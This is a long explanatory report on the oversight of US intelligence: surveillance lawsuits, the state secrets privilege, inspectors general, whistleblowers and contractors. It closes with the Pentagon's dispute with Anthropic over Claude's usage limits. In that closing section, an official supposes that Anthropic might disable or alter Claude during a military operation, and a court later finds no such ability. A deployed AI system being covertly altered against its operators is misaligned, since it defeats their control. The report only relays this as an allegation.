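In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in February 2013 that they had no standing. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs depended on a chain of assumptions:

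1. The government would target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would do so under Section 702 and not some other power.
3. The surveillance court would approve its procedures.
4. The NSA would succeed in intercepting the contacts' messages.
5. Those messages would include some to or from the plaintiffs.

The majority also did not count the plaintiffs' travel costs as an injury, because it thought people could otherwise create standing by spending money in response to a fear. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that the interceptions were about as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense. His argument about probability was stronger, particularly on the third assumption, since the surveillance court almost never refused government requests outright. The second assumption was harder for the plaintiffs, because they could not know which legal power the NSA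 was using.

The government could have told a judge privately whether it had targeted the plaintiffs' contacts. The majority rejected this idea because a terrorist could then file a lawsuit to find out whether the NSA was watching him. Even if the judge's reasons stayed secret, the terrorist could learn the answer from whether the case continued.

### The promise about criminal defendants

Solicitor General Donald Verrilli, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court, assured the justices that somebody would be able to challenge Section 702. He said that if prosecutors planned to use evidence derived from it, they would have to notify the defendant, who could then contest the surveillance. The majority repeated this assurance in its opinion.

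In fact, prosecutors had given no defendant such notice since the law passed in 2008. If messages collected under Section 702 helped the FBI obtain an ordinary surveillance court order, prosecutors told the defendant only about the order. Verrilli learned of this practice after *The New York Times* reported in 2013 that prosecutors were refusing to tell defendants about Section 702. He found no legal basis for it, and the department changed its policy. That October, Jamshid Muhtorov, a defendant in Colorado, became the first to receive notice. Verrilli seems to have believed what he told the justices, but the case ended before anyone corrected it.

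### Cases after Snowden

Edward Snowden's documents appeared less than four months after the ruling in *Clapper v. Amnesty*. One was a surveillance court order for all the call records of Verizon Business Network Services. The ACLU was a customer, so it no longer had to guess whether the NSA had its records. It sued within a week. In May 2015 an appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the ACLU had standing and that Section 215 did not authorise the program. The judges let the program continue because Congress was already debating a replacement. That autumn they refused to halt collection during the changeover to the new law.

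Even after the 2013 leak about the NSA's collection of phone records, a lawsuit could fail because of which telephone company the plaintiff used. Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, persuaded a trial judge that the program was probably unconstitutional. An appeals court overturned the order in his favour in August 2015 because he used Verizon Wireless, and the leaked document covered only Verizon's business network.

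In February 2013, a jury convicted Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He learned that the NSA's telephone records had played a part in his case only four months later, when an FBI official cited it to Congress to defend the program. In 2020 an appeals court held that the collection had been illegal and that the Constitution requires the government to notify defendants of such surveillance. The court still upheld his conviction because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial.

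To prove its injury, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that its trillion or so messages a year crossed every major cable into the country, so the NSA must have copied some of them if it was scanning even one cable, as the government had admitted. In 2021 a majority of an appeals court agreed that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue. But a different majority of the same three judges dismissed the case under the state secrets privilege, because the government could not defend itself without revealing how the scanning worked. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, as AllSides' *SCOTUS Says Domestic Spying Is Too Secret To Be Challenged in Court* (2023) notes.

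### Hasbajrami and searches without a warrant

Agron Hasbajrami got further than the civil plaintiffs because he was a criminal defendant and the government had finally notified him of the surveillance. The FBI arrested Hasbajrami, a permanent U.S. resident, in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received 15 years in prison. While he was serving the sentence, the government disclosed that some of its evidence came from surveillance under Section 702. A judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to exclude the evidence. He pleaded guilty again, keeping his right to appeal, and received 16 years, according to the John T. Floyd Law Firm's *Court Finds Fourth Amendment Applies to FISA Queries of U.S. Persons*.

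In 2019 an appeals court held that the NSA could collect a defendant's messages to a foreign target without a warrant. But it treated the FBI's later searches for him in the stored messages as separate events that had to be reasonable in themselves. It compared them to searching a lawfully seized phone, for which police normally need a warrant.

Back in the trial court, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall ruled that the searches had required a warrant. Her opinion became public in January 2025. Agents had searched over many months, so she found it "simply inconceivable" that getting a warrant would have hindered them. She still declined to exclude the evidence, because in 2011 the agents had followed court-approved rules and could not have known they needed a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) points out that the surveillance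 court takes the opposite view. If the appeals court upholds her warrant ruling, the FBI could follow the surveillance court's rules and still have evidence excluded from a New York trial. The appeals court heard arguments in April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026), but had not ruled by late that year.

Foreign governments and a European court have paid or awarded more to people in these cases than American judges have.

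| Who went to court | Result in US courts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Khaled El-Masri | Dismissed | European court ordered Macedonia to pay €60,000 |
| The five men in the Jeppesen case | Dismissed | Britain settled with two; Sweden compensated one |
| Abu Zubaydah | Request dismissed | European court ordered Poland to pay €100,000 in damages |
| The three men in the Fazaga case | Back in the trial court | None |
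| Amnesty and others | No standing | None |
| ACLU | Program ruled illegal; no order to stop it | None |
| Basaaly Moalin | Program ruled illegal; conviction upheld | None |
| Wikimedia | Dismissed | None |
| Agron Hasbajrami | Searches ruled unconstitutional; conviction stands pending appeal | None |

### Recent uses of the privilege

In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the state secrets privilege to withhold details about flights that had taken Venezuelan migrants to a prison in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg wanted the details to decide whether officials had disobeyed his order to stop the deportations. Three cabinet members signed declarations that disclosing them would harm diplomacy and national security, according to KIOS's *What is the 'state secrets privilege' invoked by the Trump administration?* (2025). Public websites had already tracked the planes, and El Salvador's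 president had posted video of the prisoners arriving. Two weeks later the Supreme Court lifted Boasberg's order because the migrants had sued in the wrong place, a ground unrelated to the privilege.

The administration claimed the privilege again that spring in the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it admitted deporting to El Salvador by mistake. Judge Paula Xinis complained at a hearing that its explanation amounted to "take my word for it".

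The privilege also affects disputes that have nothing to do with alleged abuses. In August 2026 the government used it to defeat a suit that accused it of infringing a patent and copyrights on identification software (Lidgett 2026, *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*). Judges sometimes resist, and in 2014 one refused to dismiss a challenge to the no-fly list (Federation of American Scientists, *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case*).

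### How far judges should defer

Supporters of deference argue that judges are poorly placed to predict what a foreign spy could learn from a document. A judge who reads the document in private does not hear from an opposing lawyer, so the judge may catch less than critics hope. And the president, unlike a federal judge, answers to voters for national security. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on similar reasoning in Zubaydah's case when he called for "utmost deference" to the executive's judgments.

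These are good reasons to trust officials' predictions about harm when the officials have nothing to hide. They are weaker when the officials' own agency is accused, as the Air Force was in *Reynolds*. They also don't explain why the person who was harmed should bear the whole burden of keeping the secret.

In 2008 senators from both parties proposed the State Secrets Protection Act, which would have required judges to examine the evidence themselves and look for substitutes, such as an unclassified summary. A Senate committee approved the bill, but Congress never passed it. Elsea and Liu suggest that Congress could borrow from the Classified Information Procedures Act, which already allows such substitutes in criminal trials.

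The government usually wins civil suits when it withholds secrets, but it lost its criminal case against Joseph Fernandez, part of the Iran-Contra affair, when the attorney general refused to release them. The trial judge in *Reynolds* had denied the government that advantage in civil suits by ruling for the widows when the Air Force refused to show him the report. Congress could adopt his approach for some claims, letting the government keep a secret if it paid compensation. But the government would then sometimes pay people whose false claims only secret evidence could disprove. Monteilh's reversal shows that a plaintiff's public evidence can also prove unreliable.

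Standing is harder to fix by statute. Senator Ron Wyden and others have proposed letting people challenge Section 702 surveillance if they reasonably believe it affects them and have taken reasonable steps to avoid it. The Supreme Court might reject such a law, because it held in 2021 that Congress cannot make something a concrete injury just by declaring it one. The Court would be less likely to reject a law that required the FBI to notify Americans some years after searching for their messages, unless a judge found that notice would still do harm. People who received notice could prove that the FBI had searched for their messages.

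## Inspectors general and whistleblowers inside the agencies

People who sue over secret programs usually lose because they cannot get or use the evidence. Inspectors general work inside the agencies, report to both the agency's head and Congress, and can read the files. Many of the employees who bring complaints can read them too. But inspectors general work under the supervision of the agency's head and can be removed by the president, and employees who complain may lose their careers.

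### What an inspector general can do

The CIA had inspectors general long before Congress regulated the post, and one of them wrote the 1963 report criticizing MKUltra. The agency's director chose them and could dismiss them. After Iran-Contra, Congress wanted the inspector general to be more independent, so in 1989 it made the post a presidential appointment requiring Senate confirmation and let only the president remove the holder. In 2010 Congress created a similar post for the whole intelligence community, under the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA's director kept choosing that agency's inspector general until Congress changed the law in 2014.

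The CIA's inspector general can read files, question staff and subpoena documents from outsiders. According to OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q*, an older copy of the CIA statute, the inspector general must immediately report "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the director. The director then has seven days to send the report to the intelligence committees, and may add comments.

If the director instead blocks the inquiry on security grounds, the director must give the committees the reasons, and the inspector general can send them a response. The DNI has the same power over the intelligence community's inspector general. Congress therefore learns of a formal block, but the public usually does not, so outsiders can't tell how often directors have used this power. Directors may seldom need it, since an agency can also slow an inquiry by arguing about access to files. Presidents and the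 Senate can also weaken the office by leaving it empty. The CIA had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from early 2015 until mid-2021.

### How an urgent concern reaches Congress

In 1998 Congress created a procedure for intelligence employees to take classified complaints to the intelligence committees. It covers any "urgent concern", which ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures* defines to include a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or violation of law. False statements to Congress also qualify, but disagreements about policy do not.

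Suppose a CIA clerk finds messages showing that her managers know about the airliners but have told Congress that every chip went into a missile. She takes the messages to the intelligence community's inspector general.

1. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether her complaint appears credible, according to ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*.
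2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the DNI.
3. The DNI has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the clerk can still contact the committees herself. She must first give notice and get instructions from the DNI's office on how to protect the classified material.

Under federal law, Congress should receive a credible complaint within 21 days. But the law sets no firm deadline for giving an employee the instructions she needs to go to Congress herself, and it bars courts from reviewing decisions by the Director of National Intelligence or the inspector general.

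### The Ukraine complaint

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, judged the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on 26 August, the last day the law allowed.

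Maguire did not forward it within seven days. He consulted the White House and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that he did not have to. The office's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) argues that a president's call with a foreign leader does not relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" under the DNI. Atkinson disagreed, partly because the DNI's responsibilities include foreign interference in elections. On 9 September he told the committees that a complaint existed, but not what it was about. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it and one day after House leaders announced an impeachment inquiry.

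The department's reading of the statute was plausible, since the call was diplomacy, not an intelligence operation. But it let lawyers who worked for the president decide whether Congress could read a complaint about him. Nearly 70 inspectors general signed a letter warning that the opinion would discourage whistleblowers. Congress later gave intelligence inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern (Congressional Research Service, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*).

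On 3 April 2020, two months after the Senate acquitted him, Trump told the committees that he was removing Atkinson because he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave at once. He told reporters the next day that Atkinson had taken a "fake report" to Congress, but the White House's own record of the call had confirmed much of the whistleblower's account. Atkinson said he believed he had lost his job for carrying out his legal duties.

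### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

On 21 May 2025 an intelligence employee complained that Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The classified report concerned an NSA intercept of two foreigners discussing someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Andrew Bakaj, the employee's lawyer, said Gabbard gave a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

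Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first ruled that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether it was. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she found that the allegation about the report did not appear credible, but she still could not assess the one about the lawyers. The employee decided to approach the committees directly and needed instructions from Gabbard's office. Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly.

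In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, as the intelligence community's inspector general. Gabbard approved sharing the complaint on 30 January 2026, and Fox took it to members of the Gang of Eight on 2 February, 257 days after the employee had filed it. By then *The Wall Street Journal* had learned of the complaint. CBS News reported that Fox blamed the delay on difficult classification questions, changes of leadership and a 43-day government shutdown, but the shutdown began in October, more than four months after the complaint was filed.

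Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called the coverage a smear and agreed with the inspectors general that the complaint was not credible, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the copy he read was too heavily redacted for him to judge. Bakaj then offered to brief legislators himself, but Gabbard's general counsel warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed secrets in the process, according to AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026).

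The complaint may well have been weak. Johnson, who rejected its central claim, was a career official who had also served under President Biden. But the law lets employees go to Congress even when an inspector general doubts them. To do so, the complainant needed instructions from the office of the DNI, whom the complaint accused. Congress had taken away the DNI's power to decide whether a complaint was urgent, but the DNI could still delay one by not providing those instructions.

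### Thomas Drake and his colleagues

In the late 1990s NSA engineers built ThinThread, a program for sorting internet data. They said it could hide Americans' identities until a court approved access. The agency's director, Michael Hayden, preferred Trailblazer, a much larger system that contractors would build. He argued that ThinThread could not handle the volume of data the NSA needed to process.

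In September 2002 three former NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer. Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA on the House Intelligence Committee's staff, joined them. Thomas Drake, a senior official still at the NSA, gave the investigators information. The inspector general's classified report of December 2004 supported much of the complaint and found that the agency was using resources inefficiently. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after reportedly spending more than $1 billion.

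By then the FBI was looking for whoever had told *The New York Times* about President Bush's warrantless surveillance. In July 2007 its agents searched the homes of the four people who had signed the complaint, and that November they searched Drake's. Prosecutors never charged the four, and they never charged Drake with being the *Times*'s source. But he had been talking to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the NSA, though he said he had given her nothing classified. In April 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping national defense documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison.

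In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts against Drake, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. Judge Richard Bennett had ruled that the government's proposed substitutes for some classified evidence were inadequate, and prosecutors had withdrawn documents they did not want to discuss in public. The NSA had declassified another of the documents soon after the indictment. Bennett sentenced Drake to a year's probation and community service, and called the long delay between the search and the charges "unconscionable".

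Because Drake was in contact with a reporter, it is hard to say that the government prosecuted him for using internal channels. The other four have a stronger grievance, because their complaint to the inspector general seems to have helped make them suspects. John Crane, a former senior official in that inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had given the complainants' names to the Justice Department and improperly destroyed records that might have helped Drake. In 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower cases, found enough substance in parts of his account to seek an investigation.

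In a 2012 directive, President Obama banned reprisals against intelligence employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels, and Congress wrote similar protections into law in 2014. Employees can also ask the intelligence community's inspector general to review how their agency handled a reprisal claim. But inspectors general cannot force an agency to give someone their job back, as POGO's *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* points out.

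### The CIA's review of interrogation

John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began investigating the agency's secret prisons in January 2003, after learning that a prisoner had died and that officers had used unauthorised methods on another. His review, finished in May 2004, described how an officer had threatened a bound prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Interrogators had also waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, 183 times. Waterboarding makes a person feel that he is drowning. The CIA had used far more water than the procedure it described to the Justice Department called for.

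Within weeks of CIA inspector general John Helgerson's report, CIA director George Tenet suspended the harsh techniques and asked for new legal advice. No court or congressional committee had achieved that by 2004. Helgerson succeeded because his staff could read the agency's cables and question its interrogators. But he could only recommend changes, and the Justice Department approved the techniques again in 2005. The CIA used some of them until 2007. The public could not read much of the report until 2009, when the government released a censored version in response to an ACLU lawsuit.

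In 2007 Hayden, by then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office. Officers had complained that its investigations were slow and unfair, and some may have been. Hayden assigned the inquiry to one of his own advisers instead of an outside body, while Helgerson's office was still examining what CIA officers had done to prisoners. In 2008 Helgerson agreed to changes that included an ombudsman and recorded interviews.

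### The removals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired 17 inspectors general with identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". He fired all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. One of the 17 was Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had earlier been the NSA's first Senate-confirmed inspector general.

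Congress tightened the rules after Trump removed inspectors general in his first term. Since 2022 presidents have had to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general, as Law & Crime reports. Trump gave neither, and eight of the inspectors general he fired sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that he had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and fire them again a month later. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as writing that losing 30 days at work was "not irreparable harm". She paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related one, and in July 2026 told both sides to prepare their next motions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*. The plaintiffs may still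 win back pay.

The administration also pressured the offices themselves. In autumn 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced stricter handling of complaints to his department's inspector general, and the White House withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse 2025) reported that lawmakers from both parties feared these moves would deter whistleblowers. By June 2026 Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse 2026). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

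Some offices continued to criticise their superiors. In December 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general's office, under an acting head, reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of upcoming air strikes from his personal phone.

### Removal at will

The administration argues that the president must be free to dismiss inspectors general because Article II gives him the executive power, which they use when they issue subpoenas and investigate on the government's behalf. America First Legal's *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief* (2025), which supports the government, adds that inspectors general hold broad powers and do not resemble the expert commissions whose members the Supreme Court still allowed Congress to protect from dismissal at the time.

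In June 2026 the Court removed even that exception, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. "Subordinates who exercise the president's power are subject to removal by him," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Supreme Court rejects effort to fire Fed’s Cook* (2026).

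The inspectors general can reasonably reply that the trade commission's law limited the grounds for removal, whereas theirs lets the president fire them for any reason after explaining it to Congress and waiting 30 days. They also regulate nobody and cannot order an agency to do anything. Greenblatt, a former chair of the inspectors general's council, argues in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* that they cannot oversee an agency effectively without independence.

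Lower courts have not treated *Slaughter* as ending every protection. According to Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth's *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (2026), one judge has upheld limits on removing lower-ranking officers. Wagner's *Judge* (2026) reported that in October another judge rejected the Article II argument for civil servants. The notice rule may therefore survive, but it offers little protection, because a president can remove an inspector general by writing a letter and waiting a month.

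### The privacy board without a quorum

The privacy board has five seats, no more than three of which can go to members of one party. In January 2025 Trump fired its three Democrats, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. The board needs a quorum of three members to open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. It had also lacked a quorum for most of 2017 and 2018, because nobody had filled its vacancies.

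Two of the Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court put his decision on hold. Their lawyer told the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted the clause under which members served "at the pleasure of the President" (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

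*Slaughter* makes the privacy board members' case harder. In October the Supreme Court also left in place a ruling that the president can fire members of the National Labor Relations Board, which wields "substantial executive power", according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026). The privacy board only reviews programs and gives advice, so its members can argue that they use very little executive power. The government's best answer is that Congress deleted the old clause but never replaced it with a limit on removal.

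## Private contractors in secret work

Private companies do a large share of the secret work of US intelligence agencies. Their employees build satellites and write software, and have also recruited spies in Iraq and paid bribes for information in Afghanistan, according to The Washington Post's *Top Secret America*. Much of the oversight system is designed for work done by government employees, but using contractors changes who manages the staff, who keeps the records, how well the law protects people who complain, and whom an injured person can sue.

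### What a contract changes

Suppose the CIA hires an engineering firm to design the faulty missile chips. The firm's engineers need the same clearances as CIA officers and may sit beside them, but the firm hires and fires them and sets their pay. They don't count towards Congress's limits on agency staff, so the CIA can expand a program without asking for more positions.

Federal purchasing rules allow only officials to do "inherently governmental" work, such as directing and controlling intelligence operations. A firm may advise the CIA on chips, but officials must decide whom to sabotage. In practice, an official who doesn't understand chip design will find it hard to overrule the people who do.

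The Freedom of Information Act covers agency records, so the public usually can't get a CIA contractor's internal emails and test results unless the CIA has obtained copies. Congress and the inspector general can subpoena the contractor, but they first need to know what to ask for. Even the CIA may struggle to get records, as it did in MKUltra after failing to reserve the right to inspect contractors' books.

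Suppose an engineer at the firm discovers that some of the chips went into airliners. Like a CIA employee, she can take a classified complaint to the inspector general and then to Congress. But the protections against reprisal created in 2012 and 2014 mostly left out contractors' employees, such as Edward Snowden when he leaked his documents in 2013. Congress extended the ban on reprisals to them in January 2018. The engineer still has no clear right to enforce the ban in court, because the law leaves enforcement to the president. The CIA could also end the firm's contract, and she might lose her job without anyone openly punishing her.

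An outsider injured by secret work may find the contractor easier to sue than the CIA, since the federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has allowed them. But a contractor can often share that immunity if it followed officials' valid instructions, and an agency can promise to pay the contractor's legal costs.

### Counting the contractors

Intelligence agencies take a yearly inventory of "core" contractors, who directly support government staff and often work beside them. The inventory leaves out people who deliver a finished product, such as the workers who build a satellite. Other published figures measure different things.

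| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 or 2007 | Share of the intelligence budget spent on contracts | Perhaps 70% |
| 2008 | Contractors' share of the intelligence workforce | 29% |
| 2008 | Their cost as a share of agencies' personnel budgets | 49% |
| 2010 | Companies doing top-secret work | 1,931 |
| 2010 | Contractors with Top Secret clearances, newspaper estimate | 265,000 |
| October 2010 | Contractors with Top Secret clearances, official count | 524,990 |

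The 70 percent figure comes from a slide attributed to ODNI's senior procurement official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors*. The figure is compatible with contractors' much lower share of the workforce because contracts also pay for equipment.

The Washington Post published its count of companies in July 2010 after a two-year investigation. Its reporters worked from hundreds of thousands of public records, according to the methodology note reposted in *Top Secret America* (stars2man, 2010), so they could have missed firms that left no public trace. The paper estimated that 854,000 people held Top Secret clearances, about 40 percent fewer than the 1,419,051 later given in an official report (Federation of American Scientists, 2011).

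The agencies' own inventory of contractors was also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined 287 contract records from fiscal 2010 and 2011 at the CIA, ODNI and six smaller civilian offices. GAO's *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014) reports that agencies lacked documents to support the number of contractors they reported in 37 percent of the records. In about a fifth, they had misstated the contract's cost by more than 10 percent. These rates may not hold for all contracts, because the sample left out some sensitive records and GAO did not examine the NSA or the other military agencies.

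The public version of GAO's report does not give the total number of contractors. The government still does not publish that number, so outsiders cannot tell whether intelligence agencies rely on contractors more than they did in 2010.

### The interrogation psychologists

James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen were psychologists who had helped train American troops to resist interrogation. The CIA hired them in 2002 to help design its harsh interrogations, although neither had ever interrogated a real prisoner. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, their company received $81 million before the CIA ended its contract in 2009. They also helped assess whether their own methods worked. By 2008 contractors filled 85 percent of the positions in the CIA unit that ran detention and interrogation.

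In October 2015 two former prisoners, Suleiman Abdullah Salim and Mohamed Ben Soud, sued the psychologists, together with the family of Gul Rahman, who had died in a CIA prison in Afghanistan. Judges had dismissed earlier suits over CIA detention because of the state secrets privilege, but the government did not seek dismissal on that ground in *Salim v. Mitchell*. The Senate had already published much of the story, and government lawyers instead worked to limit further disclosures.

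The psychologists argued that they had only done what the CIA asked and that they shared its immunity. The judge refused to end the case on that basis, and the two sides settled on confidential terms in August 2017, less than three weeks before the trial. Mitchell and Jessen acknowledged that they had worked with the CIA on a program that contemplated "specific coercive methods", but said they had neither known about nor consented to the abuse of the three men. The CIA had agreed in 2007 to cover the company's legal liability, so the men who designed the program faced much less financial risk than ordinary defendants would.

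### CACI at Abu Ghraib

CACI, a Virginia company, supplied civilian interrogators to Abu Ghraib, the Army-run prison in Iraq where guards tortured and humiliated detainees in 2003 and 2004. The Army had hired them through an Interior Department contract for information technology. Witnesses gave Army investigators conflicting accounts of the chain of command, and some said the contractors had supervised soldiers. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers over the abuse, but prosecutors charged nobody from CACI.

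According to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026), *Al Shimari v. CACI* began in 2008, survived more than twenty motions from the company, and was the only lawsuit by Abu Ghraib detainees to reach trial. The group's lawyers, who represented the three Iraqi plaintiffs, argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners for questioning. CACI replied that the Army had controlled the interrogators and was therefore responsible for them.

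A first jury deadlocked in May 2024. That November a second jury found CACI liable for conspiracy and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages. An appeals court upheld the verdict by two votes to one in March 2026.

The men lost the award five months later because of a Supreme Court ruling in a case about the technology company Cisco. They had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts. In June 2026 the Court held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute for violations of international norms. The appeals court then threw out the verdict on 28 August, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts.

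That reversal did not contradict the jury's findings about CACI, but it also rules out suits like Salim's, which relied on the same statute. Another federal law allows suits over torture, but only against people acting under a foreign government's authority. Victims of American contractors would therefore need Congress to create a new right to sue, or have to rely on ordinary injury law, which courts have sometimes refused to apply to contractors in war zones.

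### AT&T and the immunity of 2008

In January 2006 AT&T customers sued the company for helping the NSA with President Bush's warrantless surveillance. Their main evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. He had documents describing equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a secret room. The government joined the case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, and claimed the state secrets privilege, but in July Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss it. He held that officials and the company had already said so much that AT&T's cooperation with the government was hardly a secret.

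Congress ended the case while the appeal was pending. The 2008 law that created Section 702 also required judges to dismiss suits against telephone companies if the attorney general certified one of several facts. One was that officials had told the company in writing that the program was lawful and authorised by the president. Another was that the company had not helped at all. The judge could not reveal which one the attorney general had certified, so a customer could lose without learning whether AT&T had copied anything. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and dozens of similar cases in June 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2012.

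Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith after a terrorist attack, and that they would refuse to help in the next emergency if they were held liable for helping in this one. The first point has some force, since a company could not easily check a classified legal opinion. But the 1978 surveillance act already protected any company that had a court order or a proper written certification from the government. Congress weakened companies' reason to demand one next time by excusing those that had neither.

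### Skills, speed and the freedom to refuse

The usual argument for contractors is that agencies sometimes need skills they don't have, or need them faster than the government can hire. The Congressional Research Service quotes ODNI's head of personnel, who said in 2008 that contractors let agencies "expand and contract more readily" and should do temporary work. Using them this way was a sensible response to the sudden demand after September 2001. The claim about rare skills is harder to verify. GAO found that in 81 of the 102 records where an agency cited unique expertise as its reason for using contractors, the contract documents did not show that government staff lacked it.

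Companies can also refuse work that an employee would have to do or resign over. In 2001 the telephone company Qwest declined to give the NSA customers' call records without a court order. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had retaliated by withholding a contract. He made this claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him, so his account should be treated with caution. The NSA kept collecting records with help from other companies.

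### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In summer 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

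Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

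Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied publicly that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should direct the armed forces. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company wanted a role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said officials would have to call it for an exception to one of its limits.

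On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to work without the limits. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, and it challenged the exclusions in two courts.

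### Two laws and two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. She found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not reach Claude once the department had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked the wider ban.

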